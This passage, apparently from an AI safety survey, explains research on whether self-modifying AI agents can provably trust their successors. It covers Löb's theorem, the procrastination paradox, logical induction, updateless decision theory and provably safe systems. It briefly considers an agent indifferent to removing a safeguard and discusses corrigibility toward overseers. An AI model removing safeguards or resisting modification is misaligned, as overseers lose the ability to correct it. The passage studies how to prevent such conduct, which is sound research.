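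Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, doubted that logic was the right tool. In an online discussion, Steinhardt suggested using a supermartingale, a quantity that never rises on average from one step to the next. Suppose danger is measured from 0 to 1, where 1 means disaster, and starts at 0.01. If its expected value never rises, the chance of ever reaching 1 is at most 1%, however many steps there are. Fallenstein replied that this allows somewhat larger risks at some steps, but that most steps would still need extremely high confidence. Fallenstein also objected in the online discussion that the suggestion seemed to redescribe the goal without showing how to reach it. Steinhardt thought the new description was valuable because it suggested rules for action, such as taking a risk only when it should yield information that lowers later risks.

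Steinhardt also pointed out that people predict their own behaviour without being blocked by Löb's theorem, and that engineers routinely prove things about particular programs. A system could choose successors that are easy to reason about and attach a specific proof to each. Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning avoids the obstacle, but doubted that it is reliable enough for billions of changes. Specific proofs are also hard to provide for a long chain of successors. The first version can't analyse the design of the millionth, so it has to show that safe versions build only safe versions, which depends on trusting those versions' proofs.

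Fallenstein's reply is convincing if every part of the system may change, including the part that checks proofs. But one short proof could cover a billion versions of the purchasing agent described earlier, because the agent's filter never changed and the proof didn't depend on how the agent reasoned. Steinhardt's position looks stronger for systems like that, at least for properties that a filter can enforce. A billion changes is also far from current practice. The eight-day experiment by Srikanth and colleagues accepted seven, based on test results. The obstacle could matter more in practice if developers adopt Amin's proposal that self-modifications should carry proofs. Amin thinks the proposal is worth revisiting now that verification tools and language models have improved.

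It is less clear whether a system that doesn't reason by formal proof would have the same problem. Fallenstein thought similar paradoxes would affect simple forms of probabilistic reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form self-referential sentences, so the problem extends beyond arithmetic. But *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that a reasoner whose estimates remain open to revision may be able to trust itself, because Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to it.

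Demski still works on tiling but has since lost interest in the logical approach. Demski now expects results based on probability to be strong enough, with solutions that look less suspicious. Demski also thinks it is better to prove safety properties of a whole system than to prove that each action is safe, but still sees a possible use for reasoning like Löb's in explaining how agents could cooperate.

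## Restoring a system's trust in its successors within logic

By Löb's theorem, a theory can't prove □A → A, which says that if A is provable, then A is true, unless it already proves A. An agent may be able to approve its successors with a weaker form of trust, and several logicians and AI researchers have proposed candidates. Some proposals change the agent's theory, and others change what the agent has to prove. These changes can also make an agent trust its successors too much.

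### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step, running the same code.

Suppose the agent fully trusts its own future reasoning. It can argue that if it waits, the next version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. Either way, some version presses the button, so waiting is fine. Every later version can argue the same way, so no version ever presses it.

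In the formal version, the agent presses the button by default and waits only if it can prove that waiting is at least as good. If its theory contains □A → A for every A, it can prove this. An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't complete the proof, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as what prevents the paradox in ZFC, and warn that a fix for the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

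The procrastination paradox is a useful test, even though a deadline solves the problem with the button, because a rule that approves endless waiting can approve a successor that never does its job. Some commenters on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* doubted that the paradox matters. One noted that the argument is an induction without a base case, and that someone will press the button if the chain of agents has to end. Another found it hard to worry about a failure that needs infinite time.

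### An endless supply of theories

In the hierarchy F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, each theory proves that everything the one below it proves is true, so an agent that moves down one theory with each successor eventually runs out of theories. Fallenstein and Soares avoid this with an infinite sequence of sound theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each theory proves a weaker claim about the next. The claim covers only statements of the form "every number passes this test", where a program can carry out the test, and says that any such statement the next theory proves is true. If a program can simulate the environment, "for every n, the AI has not destroyed the world by time n" is such a statement. An agent that reasons in T₅ can then approve a successor that reasons in T₆, and so on forever.

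One way to build such a sequence is to let Tₙ be PA plus the axiom

if no number up to n is the number of a ZFC proof of 0 = 1, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

PA can check the condition for any particular n by calculation. So if ZFC is consistent, Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which is enough for statements of this form.

Each theory in the chain relies on the next, but all of them are consistent if ZFC is. Suppose that some Tₘ were inconsistent. ZFC could then prove this by calculation. ZFC can also prove that if a number k encodes a ZFC proof of 0 = 1, the extra axiom makes no claim from Tₖ onwards, so those theories are consistent, and so are all the earlier ones, including Tₘ. ZFC would therefore prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1, and by Gödel's second theorem it can prove that only if it is inconsistent.

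These theories don't justify endless waiting, because "someone eventually presses the button" doesn't have the required form. An earlier sequence, Marcello's waterfall, allowed trust in statements of every form, and according to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* it is vulnerable to the paradox. Fallenstein and Soares can still handle goals that involve total reward if later rewards count for less and less. The rewards after any given time then have a known maximum, so the comparison between two actions can take the permitted form.

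The drawback is that an agent can never keep its theory, so an agent that reasons in T₅ can't approve an exact copy of itself. *Vingean Reflection* calls this the AI suicide problem, because an agent with a strict safety requirement would want to replace itself every time it examined its own code.

### An unspecified level of trust

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, later renamed model polymorphism, lets an agent keep the same theory throughout. The theory, which we can call PAκ, is PA plus a constant κ that stands for some unspecified number. For each formula A, it has the axiom

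for every program Y, if κ > 0 and PAκ proves A(κ, Y), then A(κ − 1, Y).

So when PAκ proves something about κ steps, the agent may rely on it for only κ − 1 steps.

We can try this on the chocolate problem. Let Safe(k, Y) mean that Y accepts the chocolate and that every later version does too, through k replacements. Let D be a program that accepts the chocolate, and accepts Y as its successor if and only if PAκ proves Safe(κ, Y). Then PAκ can prove Safe(κ, D):

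1. D accepts the chocolate, which settles the case κ = 0.
2. Suppose that κ > 0 and D accepts Y. By D's rule, PAκ proves Safe(κ, Y).
3. By the axiom, Safe(κ − 1, Y).
4. So D accepts the chocolate, and any successor it accepts is safe for κ − 1 further replacements. This is Safe(κ, D).

D therefore accepts its own copy. Losing one step does no harm, because the handover to Y has already used up one replacement.

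Löb's theorem would apply if PAκ proved □A → A. For a sentence A that doesn't mention κ, the axiom gives □A → A only if κ > 0, and PAκ can't prove that κ > 0.

Someone outside the system who accepts that PA is sound can see that the new axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they are trivially true. If they are true when κ is n, then so is everything PAκ proves, which is what the axioms mean when κ is n + 1. So Safe(n, D) holds for every n, although PAκ can't prove that general statement. The method also passes the button test, because to justify waiting, the agent would have to show that someone presses the button even if κ is 0, when the axioms don't support relying on a later version.

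*Vingean Reflection* describes a case that parametric polymorphism can't handle. An agent facing a difficult decision sees a copy of itself, in the same situation, work out the answer and take action b. The agent knows the copy had a proof that b is safe for κ steps, but from this it can conclude only that b is safe for κ − 1 steps. Its own rule requires κ, so it has to repeat the copy's work.

Most of these agents have a similar difficulty when they read an old theorem in their own notebook, since the note shows only that they once proved it. Weaver's idea of letting an agent act on □A as it would on A, extended to □□A and so on, solves this problem. But it doesn't let the agent imitate its copy, because the agent can't tell how many boxes the copy's proof had.

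### A self-replacing operating system

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) adapted the method to higher-order logic (HOL), which can make general statements about functions and sets. They used HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs. Their example is an operating system that can replace itself with a new version but must never overwrite a certain file.

If every version must keep the same replacement mechanism, engineers need to establish only once that its proof checker is correct and its proofs can be trusted. But if a new version may bring its own replacement mechanism, the system needs a principle of trust that it can reuse after each update.

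To justify "if HOL proves A, then A", Fallenstein and Kumar build a model of HOL inside HOL and show that A has the same meaning inside the model as outside it. By a theorem from earlier work, whatever HOL proves is true in every model. So if HOL proves A, then A is true in this model, and therefore true.

By Gödel's second theorem, HOL can't supply such a model without an extra assumption, here that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sizes by combining sets or by taking all the subsets of a set. A proof inside the model can't use that assumption again, so trusting a proof that assumes t such cardinals, one above another, requires t + 1 of them. Each update uses up one cardinal but also leaves one fewer update to cover, so the number of cardinals needed falls along with the number of updates left. Covering any number of updates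 requires t cardinals for every number t. A Mahlo cardinal, a stronger assumption that set theorists often study, supplies them all.

Fallenstein and Kumar automated the proofs of these trust principles in about 1,800 lines of code, but they didn't build the operating system. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that they met difficulties the theory hadn't revealed, mainly because HOL lets a single statement apply to objects of many types. Kumar and colleagues later tried to prove a theorem about a toy agent of this kind in a simulated setting called Botworld. Kumar told Creighton, in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (2019), that this was a massive undertaking. The attempt produced much of the necessary infrastructure and a clearer idea of what a prototype would take.

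### A separate proof for each successor

One can also keep PA and change what the agent has to prove. One program in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* accepts a successor Y if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than the program itself. Losing in one step means refusing the chocolate, losing in two steps means accepting a successor that refuses it, and so on. The program accepts its own copy because a copy can't lose any sooner than the original.

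If PA is sound, this program never loses. It can't lose in one step, so its successors can't either, so it can't lose in two steps, and so on. Another suggestion in the same discussion is to accept Y if PA proves both that Y takes the chocolate and that Y accepts only successors the current program would accept.

The earlier program B failed to approve itself because PA would have had to prove in advance that all of its own proofs of goodness were correct. Payor's *working through a small tiling result* (May 2025) repairs this with an idea that Payor credits to a comment from 13 years earlier. In Payor's view, one proof of fixed length can't establish that later proofs of arbitrary length are correct. It is enough to prove that whenever a successor appears, it will have its own proof.

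Payor therefore replaces "good" with a new property, which we can call "certified". A program X is certified if

X accepts the chocolate, and for every Y that X accepts, PA proves that Y is certified.

The definition refers to itself only inside "PA proves", so Gödel's method of self-reference can produce a formula for it. More than one formula fits, but by Löb's theorem PA proves that they are all equivalent, so it doesn't matter which one a program uses.

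Let P accept the chocolate, and accept Y if and only if PA proves that Y is certified. With cert(X) for "X is certified" and □ for "PA proves", P can approve its copy as follows:

1. P accepts the chocolate, so P is certified if □cert(Y) holds for every Y that P accepts.
2. P accepts Y if and only if □cert(Y).
3. So P is certified if, for every Y, □cert(Y) → □cert(Y).
4. This is trivially true, so PA proves cert(P), and P accepts its own copy.

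For B, the corresponding line was □good(Y) → good(Y), which PA couldn't prove. The new definition has □ on both sides, so the proof never requires inferring a statement's truth from its provability.

PA still doesn't prove that P's successors will all accept the chocolate. An overseer has to assume that PA is sound to conclude this. If P accepts Y, then PA proves that Y is certified, so by soundness Y is certified. Y therefore accepts the chocolate, and PA proves that each of Y's successors is certified, so the same argument applies to them and to every later successor. In Payor's approach, the overseer, instead of the agent, makes the inference from provability to truth that couldn't be made within PA.

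P accepts B, and also every successor that B accepts. But it refuses a program E that accepts the chocolate and accepts Y if PA proves that PA proves that Y is certified. To approve E, PA would have to prove

for every Y, □□cert(Y) → □cert(Y).

Let Y be N, the program that always refuses the chocolate. PA proves that N is not certified, so this case amounts to □□(0 = 1) → □(0 = 1). By Löb's theorem, PA could prove that only if it also proved □(0 = 1), the statement that PA is inconsistent. If PA is sound, it does not prove this, so P refuses E. But if PA is sound, whatever it proves to be provable is provable, so E accepts exactly the same successors as P and always behaves as P does.

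Payor calls the method brittle, but hopes that it works because of a broad principle, and not only because the successor searches for proofs in the same way as the original. The method fails the button test. Suppose a program is certified if it presses the button now or hands over to a successor that PA proves is certified. Let W be a program that always hands over to a copy of itself. Then W is certified if and only if PA proves that it is. PA can therefore prove □cert(W) → cert(W), and by Löb's theorem it proves cert(W), so W passes the check even though it never presses the button.

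The chocolate problem avoids this because a refusal must happen at some definite step, and an overseer can follow the chain of proofs to that step. A program that waits forever never reaches a step at which it fails. Payor's method is therefore suited to ensuring that something never happens, but not that something eventually does.

### Milawa

Jared Davis's theorem prover Milawa has actually replaced its own proof checker, ten times in a row. Davis and Myreen explain that the original checker accepts only proofs written out in full in the basic rules of its logic, which makes them very long. A command called "switch" installs a new checker, provided that the current one has already accepted a proof of the fidelity claim:

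for every x, if the new checker accepts x as a proof of A, then there is a proof of A that the original checker accepts.

For example, the original checker needs a short derivation to get from "A or B" to "B or A", but the second checker allows this in one step. To show that the shortcut is safe, Davis wrote a function that expands the step into the full derivation and proved that the original checker would accept the result. Milawa doesn't have to run this function when it uses the shortcut because, as Moore emphasises in *Milawa*, the trusted checker has already checked an argument that the full derivation exists.

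Each new checker makes the next fidelity claim easier to prove. By the eleventh, Milawa can apply a whole sequence of its proof-finding methods as a single step. When Davis and Myreen compared the checkers on one theorem, the second took almost nine hours to check a proof and the eleventh took less than three minutes. Their attempt to produce a proof for the original checker failed after using more than 25 GB of memory.

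The fidelity claim is only that a proof exists, not that the proved statement is true, so Milawa never has to prove □A → A and avoids the obstacle of Löb's theorem. Once the new checker accepts A, though, Milawa records A as a theorem without checking a full proof. Weaver's machine could not do this, but Milawa can because its designers built the step into the program as a rule. If the fidelity claim is true, the rule adds no new theorems, since the original checker would have accepted a proof of each one.

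With this arrangement, an overseer needs to trust only the original checker. Kookamara, Davis's website, explains that A verifies B and B verifies C, so anyone who trusts A can trust the rest. The overseer doesn't have to understand the later checkers or the software that found the proofs. That software lets users skip proofs and add false axioms, because Milawa's kernel checks everything again. The kernel has 1,700 lines of code, and the original checker takes up the first 800.

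The overseer has to believe that the original logic is sound, not just consistent, because a consistent theory can prove that a proof exists when there isn't one. Davis and Myreen proved the soundness of the logic in HOL4, so an overseer who relies on their result also trusts HOL4.

Milawa's changes make it faster, but they don't let it prove anything new in principle. It would reject a checker that used an extra axiom to prove theorems the original couldn't, even if the axiom was true. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest a version for HOL that would require only that the new checker's conclusions be true. This could admit stronger checkers, but it would rely on assumptions about large cardinals. The fidelity claim also doesn't guarantee that a new checker is useful. For example, a checker that rejected every proof would satisfy it.

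An agent could follow a similar rule by accepting a successor only if that successor will never do anything the original rules forbid. The successor might find permitted actions much faster, but it could never take an action that the original rules wrongly forbid.

### What the overseer takes on faith

Each repair depends on something that the system can't prove for itself, so the overseer has to supply it.

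| Repair | What the overseer has to believe | What the system still can't accept |
|---|---|---|
| Endless sequence of theories | ZFC is consistent | A copy that keeps the same theory |
| Parametric polymorphism | PA is sound | A copy's answer to the decision it faces now |
| Fallenstein and Kumar's version | There are t nested inaccessible cardinals for every number t | A successor whose safety proof needs stronger assumptions |
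| Payor's rule | PA is sound | A successor that looks for a proof that a proof exists |
| Milawa | The original checker is sound and runs correctly | A checker that proves more than the original could |

Assuming large cardinals takes more faith than assuming the soundness of PA or the consistency of ZFC, though set theorists routinely do so. For most overseers, a bug in the program that checks the proofs is a more realistic worry than a false axiom of arithmetic, and only Milawa has a detailed answer to it. An overseer who doubts the later checkers can start from the original and repeat all ten replacements. The proofs fill a 4 GB file, and checking them on Davis and Myreen's verified software takes five days.

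Milawa's task is also easier than an agent's, because its designers could define exactly what counts as a proof in their logic without referring to anything outside the computer. The operating system's rule about never overwriting a file is nearly as clear. For an agent that acts in the world, the overseer would also have to trust the specification of "safe" and the axioms about the agent's surroundings, and none of these repairs makes either more reliable.

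## Trust based on probability instead of proof

An agent that acts only on proofs runs into Löb's theorem when it tries to trust a successor that does the same. An agent that works with probabilities needs only to give weight to its successor's confidence, which is a weaker requirement than proving the successor right. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, but he offered no result about which successors such an agent would accept. Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport built on the idea in 2025 and proved several such results.

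### Where Löb's proof breaks down

Let P(A) be the probability that a system assigns to the sentence A, and let □ₐA now mean "P(A) is at least 1 − a". Under a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, the system could prove □ₐA → A only if it could prove A.

This is false, and 0 = 1 is a counterexample. Suppose the system can prove that it gives its own theorems probabilities close to 1, and that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. It can then prove that P(0 = 1) is below 0.9, and therefore also "if P(0 = 1) is at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", because the first half is false. If that sentence were about ordinary provability instead of probability, it would express the system's own consistency, which the system couldn't prove if it was consistent.

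The original proof of Löb's theorem relies on the rule □A → □□A, which loses no precision. A system that knows its own probabilities only approximately loses a little precision at this step, so from □ₐA it can be confident only of □ₐ₊ₑA, for some small e > 0. The proof constructs a sentence L equivalent to "if □ᵦL, then A", but because of the lost precision it can derive A only from a slightly higher confidence in L than □ᵦL, and any such gap, however small, blocks the rest of the proof.

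The failure of Löb's theorem removes an obstacle to trust but doesn't give an agent a reason to trust its later self. An agent shouldn't believe "if P(A) is at least 0.9, then A" for every A, because about a tenth of the sentences to which a well-calibrated agent gives probability 0.9 are false. A more sensible principle is that if the agent learned that its later self would give A a probability of at least p, it would now give A at least p too. To state this principle, the agent needs a language that can describe its own probabilities.

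### Knowing one's own probabilities to any finite precision

By Tarski's theorem, no sufficiently expressive language can define its own truth. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a partial way around this limit by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, who showed that a language can contain its own probability function.

They require P to be coherent, which means that there is some way of weighting the possible interpretations of the language so that P(A) is the total weight of those in which A is true. Ideally, P would also know its own values exactly. For every sentence A and all fractions a and b,

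a < P(A) < b if and only if P(a < P(⌜A⌝) < b) = 1.

No coherent P can satisfy this. Gödel's method gives a sentence G equivalent to "P(⌜G⌝) < 1". As *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains, the principle would then make P(G) < 1 hold exactly when P(G) = 1. Christiano and colleagues therefore keep only one direction:

if a < P(A) < b, then P(a < P(⌜A⌝) < b) = 1.

Let G be a sentence equivalent to "my probability for G is below 0.6". If P(G) were above 0.6, the system would be certain of that, so it would be certain that G is false and P(G) would be 0. If P(G) were below 0.6, the system would be certain that G is true and P(G) would be 1. So P(G) is exactly 0.6. The system is certain that P(G) lies between 0.5999 and 0.6001, and equally certain for any narrower interval around 0.6, but it isn't certain whether P(G) is below 0.6. It gives a probability of 0.6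 to P(G) being below 0.6 and 0.4 to P(G) being at or above 0.6.

The proof that such a P exists doesn't construct one:

1. Take all the coherent probability functions that give the theory's axioms probability 1.
2. For each such function P, list the true statements of the form a < P(A) < b. Then collect all the functions that give every statement on the list probability 1. There is always at least one, because we can interpret the language's probability symbol as standing for P.
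3. These collections meet the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, so some P belongs to its own collection. This P satisfies the principle.

No program can compute P, even approximately, because such a program could separate the provable sentences of arithmetic from the refutable ones, which is known to be impossible. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* warned that the Löbian obstacle was not resolved. Resolving it would take a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it.

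P also can't be certain that it satisfies the principle, because giving the general statement probability 1 would lead to a contradiction. A later paper, *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, shows that P must give probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and one version of the principle holds. So the system can know each of its probabilities very precisely but can't believe the general claim that it does, much as PA can prove each case of Goodstein's theorem but not the theorem itself.

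### Traders who bet on mathematics

Ordinary probability theory also demands too much of a reasoner with limited time. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it hasn't calculated the digit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard that a program can meet.

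Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each day, a theorem prover adds sentences to a list. On day n, the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(A) between 0 and 1 for each sentence A, and a share in A pays $1 if A is true. A trader is a program that responds to each day's prices with orders to buy and sell shares. It exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. A value is "possible" if simple logical rules show no conflict between it and the theorem prover's list so far. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no trader running in time polynomial in n can exploit.

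*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) sketches why every price must converge. If the price of A kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could forever buy a share at 0.4 and sell it at 0.6, making 20 cents each time with little at risk. Similarly, if nobody can efficiently predict the late digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" must approach 0.1, because traders could profit from any lasting departure from that value.

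A single program can set such prices. It combines all the efficient traders into one, giving less weight to those further down the list and stopping each before its losses exceed a budget. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The theorem requires every trader's orders to change continuously with the prices.

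Because of this continuity, the market can also handle paradoxes. For the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.8", the price approaches 0.8 as n grows, and no efficient trader can predict which side of 0.8 it will fall on. So a program can do in the limit roughly what Christiano's P does.

A logical inductor can also assign a probability to a theory's consistency without proving it. If the theory its theorem prover works in neither proves nor refutes a sentence, the inductor's probability for that sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. When that theory is PA, this applies to Con(PA), the sentence stating that PA is consistent, as long as PA is sound.

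### Trust in later prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor comes to trust its later prices. Roughly, for a later day,

P_now(A, given that P_later(A) > p) ≥ p.

Given the information that its price for A will later be above 0.95, the market would already price A at 0.95 or more, even if A looks unlikely today.

The exact theorem concerns a sequence of sentences A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on that a program can write down efficiently. For each n, it compares the prices on day n with those on a later day f(n). Let wₙ be a weight that is 0 if the later price of Aₙ is at most p, rises steadily just above p, and then stays at 1. If Eₙ is the market's expectation on day n, and Aₙ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, then

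Eₙ(Aₙ × wₙ) ≥ p × Eₙ(wₙ) − εₙ,

where the error εₙ tends to 0 as n grows.

The theorem uses a gradual weight because of self-reference. Suppose A is the sentence "the later price of A will be below 0.5". If the later price is 0.5 or more, A is false, so the market should give A a probability near 0 conditional on such a price, however high the price is. A sharp threshold would make the theorem false in this case. With a gradual one, the market can trust its later prices in general and still expect to do better than them on paradoxical sentences like A.

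This avoids the Löbian obstacle because the market never has to prove that its later prices are accurate. It learns to rely on them because traders would profit if it persistently ignored them. But the theorem covers only later prices of the same market, not a successor that replaces the market with a different program.

### What a limit guarantees about one update

Suppose an overseer uses a logical inductor to judge whether a proposed update is safe, and it assigns a probability of 0.99. The theorems give the overseer no reason to rely on that number. They guarantee that certain errors tend to zero, so only finitely many exceed any given size, but the error on this update may be one of those. As Demski and colleagues point out, a logical inductor may even assign probability 1 to something false, as long as it doesn't keep making such mistakes in a pattern that a program could efficiently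 predict. We could replace its probabilities on the first million days with random numbers and it would still be a logical inductor, because no trader betting against it can make an unlimited profit in a million days.

Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem, because no program can work out how long is long enough. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence A and any margin, a day after which the price of A stays within that margin of 1 if A is provable. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable by running two searches together:

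1. look for a proof of A;
2. look for a margin and a day after the calculated one on which the price of A is still outside that margin.

If A is provable, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If it isn't, the price settles below 1, so the second search succeeds. But provability in arithmetic is undecidable, so no such program exists.

Even over a long series of updates, it isn't enough for the risk to tend to zero. Suppose the first update is safe and each later one, the nth, independently has a 1/n chance of disaster. The chance that the first N updates all go well is

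1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (N − 1)/N = 1/N,

so the chance of surviving a million updates is one in a million.

An overseer could look at the system's record instead. If 99% of the claims it priced at 0.99 turned out to be true, that is some reason to believe the next one. But a good record would count in favour of any forecaster, not just a logical inductor, and it is weaker evidence if the next update is unlike the earlier ones. Inspecting how the system works also gives the overseer little help. In the 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent". Each price balances the orders of many traders, so there may be no argument for the overseer to check, whereas a successor approved by proof comes with a proof.

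Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend logical inductors for practical use. Logical inductors are mainly useful for this problem because they show that a reasoner can have a strong form of trust in its later beliefs without contradicting itself.

### Agents with no reason to modify themselves

A logical inductor has beliefs but doesn't make decisions. Demski and colleagues study decisions, and define trust in terms of preference. One agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other agent, given the chance. The two may be the same agent at different times. A property tiles if earlier versions of an agent trust later ones in this sense.

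Many decision theories fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that considers only its present situation refuses. Such an agent would expect to gain nothing before the toss, so it would want to rewrite itself into one that pays.

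An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this by choosing the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, meaning an action for every possible observation. In UDT 1.0, it chooses each action separately but still uses its original probabilities.

The first theorem concerns UDT 1.1 and assumes a fair world, meaning that outcomes depend only on what the agent does, not on how it thinks. In such a world, an agent may do worse because it walks east, but not because it is written in C++ instead of Python. For every policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. For example, a robot could pretend to rewire itself and then act as if it had. The two policies are equally good in a fair world, so UDT 1.1 never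 strictly prefers to modify itself.

Some such assumption is unavoidable, because the world could otherwise reward agents simply for modifying themselves. But overseers may make the world unfair in this sense. If a company deploys only agents whose reasoning its staff can follow, it may accept one agent and reject another that behaves identically, so an agent may have a reason to change how it thinks.

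Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this theorem because the agent makes all its choices in one calculation, so it has no later decision to trust. Under the Vingean principle, a useful result has to allow for later choices the agent can't predict.

UDT 1.0 leaves later choices open, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, then pressing red is worth $4 on average and pressing green only $2. It may therefore press red both times and get $5 instead of $10. Such an agent could gain by turning itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

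The second theorem therefore adds the coordination assumption that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. Under this assumption and fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Demski and colleagues object that the agent then trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

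### Reasoning about a later choice without predicting it

The third theorem makes the agent reason about its decision rule. It covers only modifications that fix one other choice, and that choice can't be a further self-modification. Suppose an action m modifies the agent so that it will later choose b. The proof shows in five steps that m is worth no more than the best ordinary action:

1. By a more detailed fairness assumption, m is worth the same as an ordinary action that looks like m, followed by b.
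2. That pair is worth no more than the best pair of a present and a later choice.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well if it leaves the later choice to a calculation that picks the later half of the best pair.
4. By a coordination assumption, this calculation picks the same action as the agent's ordinary rule would.
5. The agent knows that it will follow its ordinary rule, so it can drop the condition about the later choice. What remains is the value of the best ordinary action now.

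The agent knows how it will choose but not what it will choose, as the Vingean principle requires. But Demski and colleagues consider step 3 too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and say it almost violates the principle. The proof also needs expectations about the agent's own expectations. Christiano's framework could handle these consistently, but no computer could run it.

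An appendix proves a fourth theorem with the same conclusion. It assumes that the agent expects its best choice to achieve the best available value, and that learning one of its choices wouldn't change which action is best elsewhere. Demski and colleagues prefer the third theorem.

All four theorems establish only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer self-modification. The agent may be indifferent, and could then remove a safeguard that doesn't affect its expected utility. The theorems are also about preserving the agent's way of making decisions, whatever its goals are.

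Logical induction fits badly with UDT, though it seems a natural source of the probabilities these agents need. An updateless agent judges its actions by its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest prices can be almost anything. A full description of the inductor's prices on any given day is also too long to be one of the sentences it prices that day, so an agent using it can't consider what it would do in each possible state of belief. Demski and colleagues describe an unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat that deals with the second problem. They suggest further conditions that might lead to a theorem, but haven't proved one.

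### Trust between people and AI systems

The same definition of trust applies when one of the agents is a person. People trust an AI design if they would have no reason to wish that a system built to it were different. For an AI, trusting people means being content to let them make their own choices, including whether to modify it or shut it down. AI researchers call this trust in people corrigibility. A corrigible system wouldn't resist a modification, encourage it, or manipulate the person making it.

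None of the theorems covers either case. In the five-step proof, the agent uses the same probabilities and utility function to judge both choices. A person and an AI system may disagree about the facts and about what matters, so the person may want to change a choice that the AI considers best. Demski and colleagues say that tiling theorems are still far from giving significant practical advice.

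The definition also needs care when applied to human trust, since people who have been deceived may not want to modify a dangerous system. Demski and colleagues therefore ask when trust is justified. Answering that requires evidence about the system itself as well as about what its overseers want.

### Knowing later choices only approximately

A 2026 sequel, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens step 3 of the proof. Suppose that leaving the later choice to the agent's own calculation may be up to ε worse than choosing the best pair. Self-modification can then look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε, because the error passes through the remaining steps without growing. Steps 4 and 5 can be approximate too, in which case the errors add up.

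The sequel then considers an agent that learns from repeated decisions by testing hypotheses, each specifying an action and predicting its reward. Under several further conditions, the apparent advantage of self-modification averages zero in the long run.

This guarantee about the average error is even weaker than a guarantee that the errors themselves tend to zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent could make an error of 1 in every round whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and no error in the others. It would make 1,000 errors in the first million rounds, for an average error of 0.001 per round. The average would tend to zero even though the errors never stopped or got smaller.

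One of the further conditions is that the agent's choices in different situations are statistically independent. The sequel offers two ways to avoid this condition. The agent can settle for the best result among situations where its actual choice is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other choice is. Or it can commit to trying every pair of choices infinitely often, though more and more rarely. It doesn't have to try real self-modifications, because by the fairness assumption each is worth the same as a pair of ordinary choices. But an overseer could hardly allow this experimentation if some of the ordinary choices are disastrous, and an agent that makes only one decision can't do it.

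The result still covers only modifications that change a single choice and keep the same system of probabilities. If the successor has its own system, the agent has to judge it by probabilities that the successor may not share, and the sequel does not resolve that case.

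## Building systems whose changes can be formally verified

The tiling theorems don't yet tell an overseer whether to approve a particular update. A stricter policy would be to run only systems that developers have built so that their properties can be proved. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that this is the only way to control AI systems at least as capable as people. They point out that even a superintelligent system can't prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible.

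Rice's theorem and the results of Moser and colleagues don't rule out this policy, because the overseer can reject any program that lacks a proof.

### Code that carries its own proof

The basic technique is proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. The supplier of a program attaches a formal proof that it meets a given specification, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Early uses involved modest properties, such as never treating a number as text.

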